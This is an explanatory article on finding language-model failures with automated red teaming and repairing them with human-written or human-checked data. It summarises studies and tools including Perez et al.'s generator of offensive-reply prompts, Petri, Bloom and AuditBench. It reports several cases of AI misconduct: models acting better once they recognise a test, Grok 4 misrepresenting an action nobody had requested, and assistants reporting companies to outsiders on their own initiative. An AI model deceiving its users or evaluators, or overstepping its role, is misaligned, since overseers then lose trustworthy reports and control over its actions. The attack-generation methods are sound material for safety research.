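# Combining automated failure discovery with human-written training data: division of labour and cost

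## How a model's errors are found and repaired

Combining automated failure discovery with human-written training data is a way to improve a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. One model searches for mistakes in another, called the target model, and people write, choose or correct the examples that developers then use to retrain the target model. A test input is a question or text given to the target model to see whether it fails. Automated probing means generating many test inputs with a model and scoring the target model's answers automatically. It can find more failures in an afternoon than a team of people could write down in a week. There is less agreement on what to do with those failures and how much of the work still needs a person.

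### Fine-tuning and the human part in it

Developers usually repair a model's errors by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The software shows the model an example, measures the probability the model gave each correct next word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise that probability. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still under revision, that the original training has the same objective. In practice, though, fine-tuning software leaves the user's question out of the calculation, so the model learns only from the answer. It also makes each adjustment ten to a hundred times smaller, which helps preserve what the model can already do.

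An annotator is a person paid to write, label, compare or check training examples. Writing means producing the whole example, such as a question with a good answer. Labelling means assigning the correct category to an existing text. Comparing means reading two answers to the same prompt and marking the better one, which produces a preference pair. Checking means reading what a model has written or labelled and accepting, rejecting or correcting it.

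InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained on both human-written answers and human rankings. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who wrote some of the prompts. The contractors also wrote good answers for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers for another of 33,000. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. If it gives two answers the scores a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices, and the reward model can then grade any number of new answers without a person.

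Synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model has written or labelled, has since replaced much of this work. According to Lambert, synthetic answers have largely displaced human ones for teaching models to follow instructions, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Academic studies find that synthetic preference pairs are about as good as human ones, but leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

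### Single errors and failure modes

A sentiment classifier is a model that decides whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Microsoft researchers found that a commercial one rated "I don't think I've ever had a nicer time in my life" as negative. This single error could have any number of causes. A failure mode is a class of inputs, describable in words, on which the target model errs much more often than elsewhere, so the error belongs to one only if the classifier also errs on other sentences of the same kind. The description matters as much as the error rate, because an annotator or a model can use it to write further examples.

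Overall accuracy can hide a failure mode. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, on film reviews. On reviews containing negation, the models were right 91.5% and 93.9% of the time. The researchers then wrote simple sentences with the negation at the end, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." BERT failed on 84.8% of them and RoBERTa on 7.2%, while commercial classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed on between 90% and 100%. BERT's problem is therefore better described as negation at the end of a sentence than as negation in general.

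Those models have long been superseded, but newer ones still handle negation poorly. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, paired ordinary questions with negated ones, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". Models that had answered the ordinary question correctly often gave the same answer, here Madrid, to the negated one. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40%. Hardly anybody asks such questions, so the figures measure a gap in ability but give little indication of how often users encounter it. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports the same pattern on a different dataset, where most models answered positive prompts almost perfectly, but all were markedly less accurate on negated ones.

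How finely to draw the classes is a matter of judgement. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) propose the capability slice, a group of test items that share the same kind of source information, task, solving operation and answer format. They argue that a benchmark score is too coarse to locate a weakness and that a single item is too noisy to trust.

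### The repair loop

Repair proceeds in a cycle of five steps, here with the sentiment classifier as the target model.

1. Test. Someone, or some program, gives the classifier a large number of sentences and compares its verdicts with the correct ones.
2. Group the errors. The failures go into classes, and each class gets a description, such as praise that contains "don't think". This step also has to ask whether the training data is at fault at all.
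3. Make data. Annotators or a model produce new sentences of that kind with correct labels. Training examples made for one identified failure mode are targeted data. They should include the neighbouring cases the classifier already gets right, or it may learn that every sentence with "don't think" is positive.
4. Retrain. Developers fine-tune the classifier on the targeted data, usually mixed with ordinary examples to protect its other abilities.
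5. Retest. The classifier faces fresh sentences from the repaired class and a broad selection from outside it. If new failures appear, the cycle starts again.

Rushing does the most damage in the last two steps. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 against their reward model, its scores fell on several public benchmarks of reading comprehension and translation. They greatly reduced the drop by mixing in updates on the original training text. A repair can also overcorrect. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, describe a classifier that, after a repair, stopped rating neutral remarks about immigration as negative but began rating hostile ones as neutral.

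A repaired model must be retested on new inputs, because its answers to prompts it was trained on show only what it has memorized. *CART* (2026), which presents an automated search for prompts that draw harmful answers from chat models, lists precautions for using such prompts as training data. Developers would first remove duplicates, check where each prompt came from, and have people or several judging models review it. After training, they would run the whole search again from new starting points and confirm that the repaired model had not begun to refuse harmless requests.

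### Three ways to staff the loop

Either people or models can do each step except retraining, which is computation. Developers mostly divide the other steps between people and models in one of three ways.

| Step | People throughout | Models throughout | Hybrid pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | People write test inputs | A model generates and scores them | A model generates and scores them |
| Group the errors | People name the classes | A model sorts the failures | A model, a person, or both |
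| Make data | People write and label examples | A model writes and labels examples | People write, choose or correct examples |
| Retest | People write new inputs | A model generates new inputs | A model generates new inputs |

CheckList, the method Ribeiro and colleagues used on the sentiment classifiers, organises hand-written tests in a grid. The rows are abilities the task requires, such as vocabulary, negation or the order of events, and the columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known answers. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the answer. Swapping one place name for another changed the output of Google's classifier in 20.8% of cases. A directional test changes the input so that the answer should move in a known direction. Adding an insult to a tweet should never make the classifier rate it more positively,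 but Google's score rose noticeably in 34.6% of cases.

The tester writes templates to fill the grid quickly. For example, a template made of "I", a negation, a positive verb, "the" and a noun yields 300 sentences from five negations, six verbs and ten nouns. A small language model can suggest words for the gaps, but the tester decides what to test and what counts as correct.

In one trial, 18 practitioners each had two hours to test a model. Those without CheckList found 2.2 serious faults on average, those given only its list of abilities found 5.5, and those also given its templates found 6.2. With six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 means little. Most of the improvement came with the list of abilities, which suggests that testers mainly lack an idea of where to look.

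CheckList finds faults but doesn't repair them. Adversarial data collection does both, by paying people to write examples that a given model gets wrong and then using those examples as training data. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a web platform for this. An annotator types an example and immediately sees the model's answer. If it differs from the annotator's, other people check that the annotator is right. At the end of each round, developers retrain the model on the collected examples and put the new version on the platform for annotators to try to fool again.

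Dynabench's first four tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, classifying sentiment, and detecting hate speech. Confirmed model errors made up 33% to 44% of the examples collected. For hate speech, trained analysts produced 41,255 entries over four rounds. For about half the entries in the later rounds, they also wrote a minimally changed version with the opposite label, to show the model the boundary between hateful and non-hateful text. The error rate fell from round to round, and the final model scored 94% on an independent set of diagnostic tests.

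Kiela and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the method. A question-answering model trained only on adversarial examples got worse at ordinary questions, though training on a mixture of both avoided this. Annotators may also focus on one flaw of the current model. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) makes the same criticism and adds that a large collection of adversarial examples probably gives rare events too much weight. Errors also become harder to find as the model improves. In the later rounds of an earlier project, fewer than one in ten attempts by crowd workers produced a confirmed error. According to *Dynatask* (2022), later teams on the platform tried giving annotators a generative model as an assistant, a step towards the hybrid.

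A chat model's replies have no single correct answer to be checked against, so an annotator's judgement replaces the label. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowd workers try to provoke a model into harmful replies. At every turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Over 38,961 attacks, the workers both searched for failures and produced preference pairs, which Anthropic used to train a model that scores harmlessness.

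At the other extreme, no person writes any of the new examples. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (MNN Team, 2026) describes how a group at Alibaba trained a small model for phones. One software agent sorts the model's failed answers into a scheme of 1,511 categories. Another sets a quota of new examples for each category and language. A third writes the examples without access to the original test questions, removes duplicates and screens for leaked test material. The model then trains again. This loop produced 116,600 of the final 3.16 million examples. The finished model beat others of its size, but it had also learned from four specialist models, so its scores do not show how much the loop contributed. *LoopTool* (2025) automates a similar cycle for models that call external software, and its 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the 32-billion-parameter model that had generated its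 data.

In a hybrid pipeline, a model finds the failures and people supply or check the data used to repair them. The work is divided this way because a model can propose hundreds of tests in the time a person needs to write a few, but many of those tests are invalid, and a person can quickly identify the invalid ones.

### The case for the hybrid

The argument for this arrangement rests on four independent premises. Where one of them fails, a different arrangement is better.

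1. Generated tests find failures more cheaply than people do, without missing the important ones. The cheapness is easy to believe. The rest is harder to establish, because a generator may produce endless variations on familiar failures and never reach the one that matters, and a count of failures would not reveal it. People leave gaps too: about 50 of the 324 crowd workers in the study by Ganguli and colleagues made some 80% of the attacks. The researchers planned to compare the harms that manual and automated searches uncover but left this to later work. If generated tests do miss the serious failures, people should go on doing the searching.

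2. These failures form classes that more data repairs without damage elsewhere. Li and colleagues have a case on each side. They broke down a model's weakness in mathematics by the operations involved and chose training examples for the worst combinations. The share of problems from a 2025 competition that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 6.67% to 26.67%, with general performance essentially unchanged. In their other case a model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks had dropped by almost half. The model was often giving the right answer and then failing to stop, because a setting had excluded the end-of-text marker from training. Correcting the setting raised the score from 25.14 to 66.44, and no new reasoning examples would have addressed the cause. Negation may be an intermediate case. Yoon and colleagues reduced the failures with less harm to other abilities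 than ordinary fine-tuning caused, and they did it by changing the training objective to demand a larger correction where the model had been more confident.

3. Human work on those classes adds something that generated data lacks. Lambert offers a rule of thumb for preference data: human data is "high-noise and low-bias", synthetic data the reverse. Annotators make scattered mistakes, which largely cancel out over many examples, while a model that misjudges a kind of case will tend to misjudge it every time. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, gives this premise some trouble. Classifiers trained on a model's labels beat those trained on human labels for three of the four underlying models tested, at less than a tenth of the price. But more of their errors came with high confidence: 11% to 39% of errors, depending on the labelling model, against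 2% to 14% with human labels. That matters for any pipeline that sends only doubtful cases to a person, since a confident error never reaches one. If people add nothing, models should do the whole job.

4. The saving exceeds the cost of set-up and checking. Suppose a person working alone spends h on finding one genuine failure, and the hybrid spends g on generating tests and c on checking them for each genuine failure it finds, after a one-off outlay of S. The hybrid is cheaper only when the number of failures is greater than S / (h − g − c). If generation yields mostly invalid tests, c grows until the denominator vanishes and no volume of work recovers the outlay. For a small project with a dozen known faults, writing the examples by hand may well be the sensible course. Against a loop staffed by models alone the comparison is different, because adding people nearly always adds cost, and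 the hybrid then has to earn its place by producing a better model.

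## Finding failures by generating test inputs

The case for a hybrid pipeline begins with the claim that a model can find failures more cheaply than people can, without missing the important ones. An experiment at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives good evidence that a model is cheaper, but mixed evidence that it catches the important failures. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for another and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. Earlier teams had mostly relied on people to write the attacks, and people overlook things. Microsoft prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse, but withdrew it in 2016 after users found one the company had missed and provoked Tay into sending racist and sexual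 tweets to more than 50,000 followers.

### Generate, reply, score

The target model was a chatbot made from Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The procedure had three stages.

1. Generate. Gopher also wrote the test inputs. The researchers gave it the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and the number 1, and it continued the list. They sampled its words with some randomness, so that each run gave a different question, and kept 500,000 distinct ones.
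2. Reply. The chatbot answered every question.
3. Score. A classifier estimated the probability that each reply was offensive. A reply counted as a failure at 50% or more.

The classifier was a much smaller version of Gopher. The researchers had fine-tuned it on labelled conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots, so the scoring still depended on human work even though nobody wrote the questions by hand.

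Searching for another kind of failure requires a new heading and a new scoring rule. Perez and colleagues usually found a heading that worked within a few minutes. Using one about phone numbers and a text pattern that recognises them, they found phone numbers in 3,206 of 100,000 replies. Of the 2,790 different numbers, 479 appeared in Gopher's training data, including about 200 helplines. In one reply, the chatbot gave a hospital's number as its own. Among the replies to the original 500,000 questions, 1,709 repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data.

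### Hit rate against diversity

The hit rate is the share of test inputs on which the target model fails. For the 500,000 questions it was 3.7%, or 18,444 offensive replies. Researchers call this method zero-shot because the generator sees no example questions. Perez and colleagues then used the results to build three more aggressive generators.

The few-shot method puts five earlier questions into the list before the generator continues it. The software picks them at random but gives more weight to those that drew offensive replies. If r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive, a question's chance of selection is proportional to e^(r/0.1). A question with r = 0.9 is therefore about 55 times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0.5.

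In the supervised method, the researchers fine-tuned the generator on the zero-shot questions that had caused failures. They made only one pass through the data so that the generator would not memorize it.

In reinforcement learning, the generator writes a question, the chatbot replies, and the generator receives a reward of −log(1 − r), which is about 0.7 when r is 0.5 and 4.6 when r is 0.99. Training makes highly rewarded questions more likely. With this reward alone, the generator would eventually repeat one successful question, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour and tried three penalty strengths.

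The table shows the results from Perez and colleagues and includes questions written by paid human adversaries for comparison. The last column is the share of three-word sequences that are distinct, so a higher figure means more varied questions.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
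| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
| People | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

With the weakest penalty, the chatbot gave an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The generator had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, which often produced a bad answer. A thousand of this generator's questions produce about 420 failures, most of which probably need the same repair, while a thousand zero-shot questions produce only 37 failures, but on a wider range of subjects.

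A developer who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model needs varied test inputs. Once they know the failure mode, a narrow generator becomes useful because it can supply many examples of one kind for training and retesting.

This trade-off does not always hold. Perez and colleagues repeated the few-shot method with a smaller generator of 7 billion parameters and steadily strengthened the preference for questions that had worked. The hit rate reached 13.4%, compared with 4.3% for the same model's zero-shot questions, and variety hardly changed. However, the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 4.8% to 36.1%. Offensive replies to such questions are still failures, but they are weaker evidence of what ordinary users will encounter.

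### From failures to failure modes

Writing targeted data from 18,444 unsorted bad replies is hard, so Perez and colleagues grouped the questions that had caused them. They represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways, and averaged the lists over each question. They then applied k-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centres, here 100, among the questions and assigns each question to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the assignment and the move until the groups stop changing.

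The researchers still had to read each group to see what its questions had in common. One group asked what the chatbot would do if it could act without consequences, such as what it would steal, and the chatbot tended to play along. Another asked about embarrassing or hilarious moments, and the replies were often vulgar. The researchers concluded that the chatbot needed more examples of a speaker rejecting the premise of a question or declining to answer it, which is specific enough for an annotator to start writing them.

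In a second analysis, the researchers listed the 100 noun phrases that most strongly predicted an offensive reply. For instance, the classifier marked 82.2% of replies containing "an idiot" as offensive. Another phrase on the list, "this joke", led them to a joke about dyslexic people that occurred 546 times in the training data. The sensible fix in that case is to delete existing data, which requires no new writing from annotators.

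Perez and colleagues proposed these repairs but did not retrain the chatbot, so their experiment tests how to find failures, not how to fix them. Their clusters also contain only failures, so a large cluster may just mean that the generator often produces questions about that subject.

A newer approach, abstractive red-teaming, searches directly for categories of user queries that reliably make a model behave out of character. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced it in March 2026. The method describes each category in ordinary language, so its results are named classes from the start.

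### What people and models each find

The human adversaries' questions had a hit rate of 11.7%, about three times that of zero-shot generation, with almost the same variety. Among the large model's methods, only reinforcement learning had a higher hit rate. Zero-shot generation still found far more failures because it produced many more questions. It found 18,444, whereas the human dataset's 2,598 conversation-opening questions would yield about 300 at the 11.7% hit rate.

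The generator also turned up phrases that the people had not. Of the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive replies, 37 appeared nowhere in the human-collected dataset. Perez and colleagues made a similar list from the generated questions that led to offensive replies, and 35 of those 100 phrases were missing from the human dataset. The people were more confrontational, with 36% of their questions themselves offensive, compared with at most about 19% for the large generator. Many generated questions were harmless but still drew a hostile reply. For example, when asked what its dream life looked like, the chatbot answered, "If I told you that, I'd have to kill you."

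Perez and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of search complement each other, which is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The people had been attacking other chatbots, so some phrases may be missing because those chatbots never used them. The generator had also asked nearly 200 times as many opening questions. The difference in tone depends partly on the settings, since the smaller generator could be made to ask offensive questions as often as people did. Most importantly, the researchers counted what the people had missed but not what the generator had missed, which a developer needs to know before dispensing with human testers.

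Evidence from security testing also favours automation. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 69.5% with automation and 47.6% without on a public platform of puzzles about breaking into AI systems. However, the few users who automated may simply have been more skilled.

Human searches also have gaps, some of them caused by the workplace. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. One worked at a social media company where each team member monitored an assigned set of keywords. Another wrote prompts from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. A third said that testers who know how a model was trained look for faults where its developers have already put defences. Several described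 pressure from managers not to find too much. A generator isn't subject to that pressure, though managers still decide what happens to its findings.

### Errors in the scoring

Automated probing depends on accurate scoring. The classifier that Perez and colleagues used agreed with the human labels 84.5% of the time on the dataset of provoked conversations. When the questions are ordinary, offensive replies are rare, so false alarms can far outnumber real failures even if the false-alarm rate is low.

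Suppose that 1% of the 500,000 replies, or 5,000, were really offensive, and that the classifier caught 90% of them but also flagged 2.8% of the harmless replies. It would flag 4,500 offensive replies and 13,860 harmless ones. The total, 18,360, is close to the number the researchers reported, yet three-quarters of the flags would be mistakes. These rates are invented, and the real ones may have been much better. But the number of flagged replies doesn't show whether the classifier is accurate, so a person has to read a sample to find out.

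A classifier can also learn a misleading pattern from its training data. When Perez and colleagues applied theirs to the questions, it marked them as offensive 3.5 times as often as the replies. In the human dataset, the person provoking the chatbot had always spoken first, so the classifier had learned to associate the first message with offence. Adding "Hello" to the start of the conversation made the question the second message and removed the effect.

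False alarms waste a reviewer's time, but misses are worse because they go unnoticed. A hate speech classifier, for example, will not flag false medical advice. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the classifier's threshold, which catches more failures but raises more false alarms, and having a person or another classifier check the flagged replies. They give the same advice about their search for groups of people whom the chatbot discussed offensively. The groups were generated by a model and included "people who like brunch" and "Gnomes".

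### Automated auditors

By 2025 the generator could hold a conversation, invent documents and simulate software. In October of that year Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses these abilities. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model then makes a plan and talks to the target model, simulating the user and any tools the target tries to use. If one line of conversation is unproductive, the auditor can go back and try another. A judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception or flattery, and people review the most worrying transcripts. The first trial tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions.

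Such a tool can help describe a failure mode. In one case, some models acting as assistants inside fictional companies tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. The researchers varied the scenario one factor at a time and found that the models reported more often when their instructions gave them more freedom, when the company's leaders were involved, and when the wrongdoing was more serious. But some also reported companies for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that the models were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. Changing one factor at a time gives firmer evidence about the boundaries of a failure mode than a cluster of similar questions.

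Petri is for exploration, while its companion, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures how often a known behaviour occurs. It starts from a written description of the behaviour. One stage works out what would count as an instance, a second writes varied scenarios, a third plays them out with the target model, and a fourth scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues built tests for four behaviours and ran them on 16 models, and say that designing and generating the tests took only a few days.

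To check the judge, the researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked the transcripts much as they did, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean the same order. Agreement was strongest for very high and very low scores, which is where it matters most if the result depends on a threshold. However, the sample was small, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying this model's mistakes, so the correlation may overstate how well the judge agrees with people.

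### Blind spots and rare failures

A generator tends to produce questions about subjects that were common in its training data. Perez and colleagues tried to compensate by generating half a million questions, hoping to include a few on any given subject. They also expected a model to be good at finding its own faults, because a generator and target built from the same model contain the same information. In one case, the generator produced a question asking for an organisation's email address, which the chatbot had memorised.

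Gupta and colleagues measured how much the choice of generator affects test results. When they asked several models to write scenarios for testing political bias, GPT-5 produced mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 produced more with a Democratic slant than any other model. In another test, four models acted out the same scenarios with a target that had been secretly instructed to become more and more peppy. The scores of this target and an ordinary model differed by about 6 points when any of the other three models ran the conversation, but by only 1 point when GPT-5 did, so a developer relying on GPT-5 alone would probably have missed the trait. Using several generators is an obvious precaution, although models trained on similar text may miss some of the same failures.

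Planting a fault in advance is one way to find out what an auditor misses. Gupta and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to show ten quirks, and Bloom could tell the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers found from the transcripts that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. *AuditBench*, which Anthropic released in March 2026, extends the idea to 56 models with implanted behaviours. Unlike the experiment with Gopher, these tests can show which faults an auditor missed, but only among those that somebody thought to plant.

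Rare failures are hard to find even when the behaviour is known. If a model fails once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 100 ordinary conversations has a 99% chance of finding nothing, but a million conversations with users would produce about 100 failures. Scenarios designed to provoke the behaviour improve the odds, but perhaps not enough. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) compares Bloom's ordinary sampling with a search that steers the target model towards the behaviour. For six combinations of model and behaviour, it took between 11 and 898 ordinary samples to match the score of one steered sample, with a median of 48.5.

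A low score from ordinary sampling can therefore be misleading. Bloom made Qwen3.5-4B look more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B on encouraging delusions, encouraging self-harm and giving dangerous medical advice, but the steered search found them equally unsafe. Likewise, a repaired model could pass a retest only because the test was too weak. All four models in the study had only about 3 to 4 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for the largest models.

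The steered search also avoids the problem seen with the invisible questions. Bloom generated 100 scenarios for each behaviour beforehand, and Skapars and Manino kept them fixed, so the search could not improve its score by drifting to a single subject. The replies were about as varied as those from ordinary sampling. But variety between scenarios still depends on the model that writes them, and Skapars and Manino acknowledge that a scenario the auditor cannot generate goes untested.

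### Tests that look like tests

Capable models often recognise that they are being tested and may then behave better, which makes an audit too optimistic. This was hardly a problem with the chatbot of 2022, but Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) is largely an attempt to deal with it. The researchers added an automatic check that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before sending them. They also added concrete names and background to the seed instructions by hand, so that the auditor had less to invent.

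The outcome measured was how often models said in their reasoning that they were being tested. For Claude models, the rewritten instructions reduced this by a median of 21.7%, the automatic check by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. A model may also suspect a test without saying so, which this measure would miss.

When the test inputs became more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, the researchers thought some models had probably missed the opportunities for misbehaviour rather than improved. Those opportunities now came later in the conversation and among more everyday material.

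Petri's third version has an add-on that tests a model with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that others will regard the results as neutral.

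### What people do with the output

Ren and colleagues report the views of 15 red teamers on automated tools. Eleven had high hopes for such tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate, poor in performance or unsuited to their needs. One red teamer said that detecting harmful content often takes human thinking. The sample is small, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience. The interviews also took place before Petri's release, so the complaints are about an earlier generation of tools.

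Even so, the interviewees wanted to automate some of the work. One needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a model but found few good examples, so he had ChatGPT write variations on them. His team adopted the method. Another thought that experts in each field should write the first examples and principles, which developers could then use to build an automated tool.

Anthropic's accounts of its own work describe a similar division. People think of situations worth testing, drawing on real incidents and conversations with colleagues. They try rough seed instructions on a few models, read the transcripts and revise the instructions when the auditor behaves oddly. In the January 2026 release, two auditors each tested every target model with 181 seed instructions, and three judges scored every transcript. This produced 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per model, so people mostly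 use the scores to decide where to look.

Reading transcripts can show what behaviour led to a score. Grok 4 had scored badly for deceiving users, and in the transcripts it would take an action nobody had requested and then misrepresent that action when questioned.

Automated probing can produce harmful text far faster than people can read it, and Ren and colleagues found that most of their interviewees' companies offered no formal psychological support to those who had to read it. Reading only the highest-scoring transcripts reduces the burden, but reviewers then miss any failures that the judge model scored low. To estimate how many they miss, they also have to read a random sample of the transcripts it rated as harmless.

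## Telling a repairable class of errors from scattered mistakes

Automated probing finds both failure modes and unrelated mistakes. The second premise in the case for a hybrid pipeline is that failures form classes, and that more data repairs these classes without causing damage elsewhere. Some classes may not be repaired by more data, so a developer should check both parts of the premise before paying for new examples.

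The simplest check is whether similar inputs also fail. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes an automated system that retrains small language models on errors they make in use. Before building a training set, the system confirms that each suspected weakness is systematic and doesn't come from an unlucky sample. It then adds the failing examples it generated during this check to the training set.

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this check part of the search. Its program asks a target model questions with known answers, dividing them between new topics and small variations on questions that have already caused failures. Another model then describes each error, and software groups the failures using both the question and the error description. Two failures therefore count as similar if the model went wrong in the same way, not merely because they share a topic.

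ProbeLLM's grouping method forms groups only where failures are dense and leaves isolated ones out, whereas the k-means clustering applied to Gopher's offensive replies assigned every question to a cluster. Across five target models, between 32% and 51% of the failures fitted no group. On Llama 3.1 8B, 37% of the failures ProbeLLM found were ungrouped, compared with 61% and 77% for two older search methods. ProbeLLM's figure is lower partly because its search produces variations on one question, which naturally fall close together.

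### How many errors belong to a class

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) propose two measures for deciding whether a group of questions deserves attention. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. A group called "complex problem solving" might have high coverage but a low error ratio, because it would also contain many questions the model answers correctly. A very narrow group might have a high error ratio but low coverage.

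The researchers applied these measures to 4,900 school mathematics problems already sorted into 49 curriculum standards. They set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, which means the model gets at least one problem in three wrong. Five standards met this threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo and together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one standard met it for GPT-4o, and it accounted for 11.2% of that model's errors. These shares may be somewhat low because the analysis excludes one standard with an accuracy of 0%. Even so, most of GPT-4o's mistakes seem to have been spread thinly across the curriculum.

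Errors that look scattered across a curriculum may belong to classes that the curriculum doesn't recognise, such as problems with irrelevant numbers in them. Huang and colleagues compared successive GPT and Mistral models and found that failures fell into fewer, tighter clusters as the models improved, often in specialised subjects such as one area of atomic physics. If that pattern is general, developers need finer categories to find the failure modes that remain in newer models.

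### Testing whether more data would help

He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023), in *Targeted Data Generation*, offer a way to estimate whether a class is repairable before anyone makes new data for it. They worked with classifiers, so every example had a correct label. Their method divides a set of labelled examples, which the target model has not trained on, into clusters. It then uses part of each cluster as a stand-in for the data that annotators might later supply:

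1. Keep back some of the cluster's examples for testing.
2. Retrain the target model on its original training data mixed with the rest of the cluster.
3. Compare the old and new models on the examples kept back, and again on the whole labelled set.

The comparison on the examples kept back gives generalization in context, or GC:

GC = new accuracy on the cluster − old accuracy on the cluster

A high GC means that the model can learn from some examples in a cluster and apply the lesson to the others. A low GC means either that the model has already learned what it can from such examples or that the cluster is too hard for it. GC should also be near zero for a random collection of examples, because training on some of them gives the model nothing specific to apply to the rest.

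The comparison on the whole set gives interference in context, or IC:

IC = old accuracy on everything − new accuracy on everything

Here a positive value means damage. A negative one means that the repair improved the model overall.

The method maximises GC − IC, which gives a single cluster a great deal of weight. In one experiment, the clusters chosen for repair averaged 88 examples in a test set of 4,908. A gain of 10 percentage points on such a cluster adds only about 0.2 points to overall accuracy, yet the rule would allow almost 10 points of overall damage in exchange. That may be reasonable if the cluster contains, say, every mention of one religion. A developer with less at stake could give IC more weight.

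### Choosing how to form the clusters

He and colleagues used the rule to choose among three ways of clustering texts. The first used a general-purpose model to represent each text as a list of numbers and grouped similar lists. The second took the numbers from the target model, at the layer just before its final decision, so that texts the target model treats alike would share a cluster. The third did the same but allowed only one correct label in each cluster.

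The methods were tested on two target models. BERT classified sentences from film reviews in the SST dataset as positive or negative, and RoBERTa judged whether one sentence follows from another in the MNLI dataset. The last column below shows the result of applying the rule to the published values.

| Task | Basis of the clusters | GC | IC | GC − IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Random | −0.0010 | 0.0000 | −0.0010 |
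| SST | General-purpose model | 0.0064 | 0.0000 | 0.0064 |
| SST | Target model | 0.0110 | −0.0002 | 0.0112 |
| SST | Target model and labels | 0.1319 | 0.1930 | −0.0611 |
| MNLI | Random | −0.0007 | 0.0002 | −0.0009 |
| MNLI | General-purpose model | 0.0013 | 0.0011 | 0.0002 |
| MNLI | Target model | 0.0280 | −0.0017 | 0.0297 |
| MNLI | Target model and labels | 0.0434 | 0.0023 | 0.0411 |

On SST, the rule chooses clusters based on the target model alone. Adding labels gives a much larger gain within the cluster, 13 percentage points on average, but lowers performance on the whole set by 19 points.

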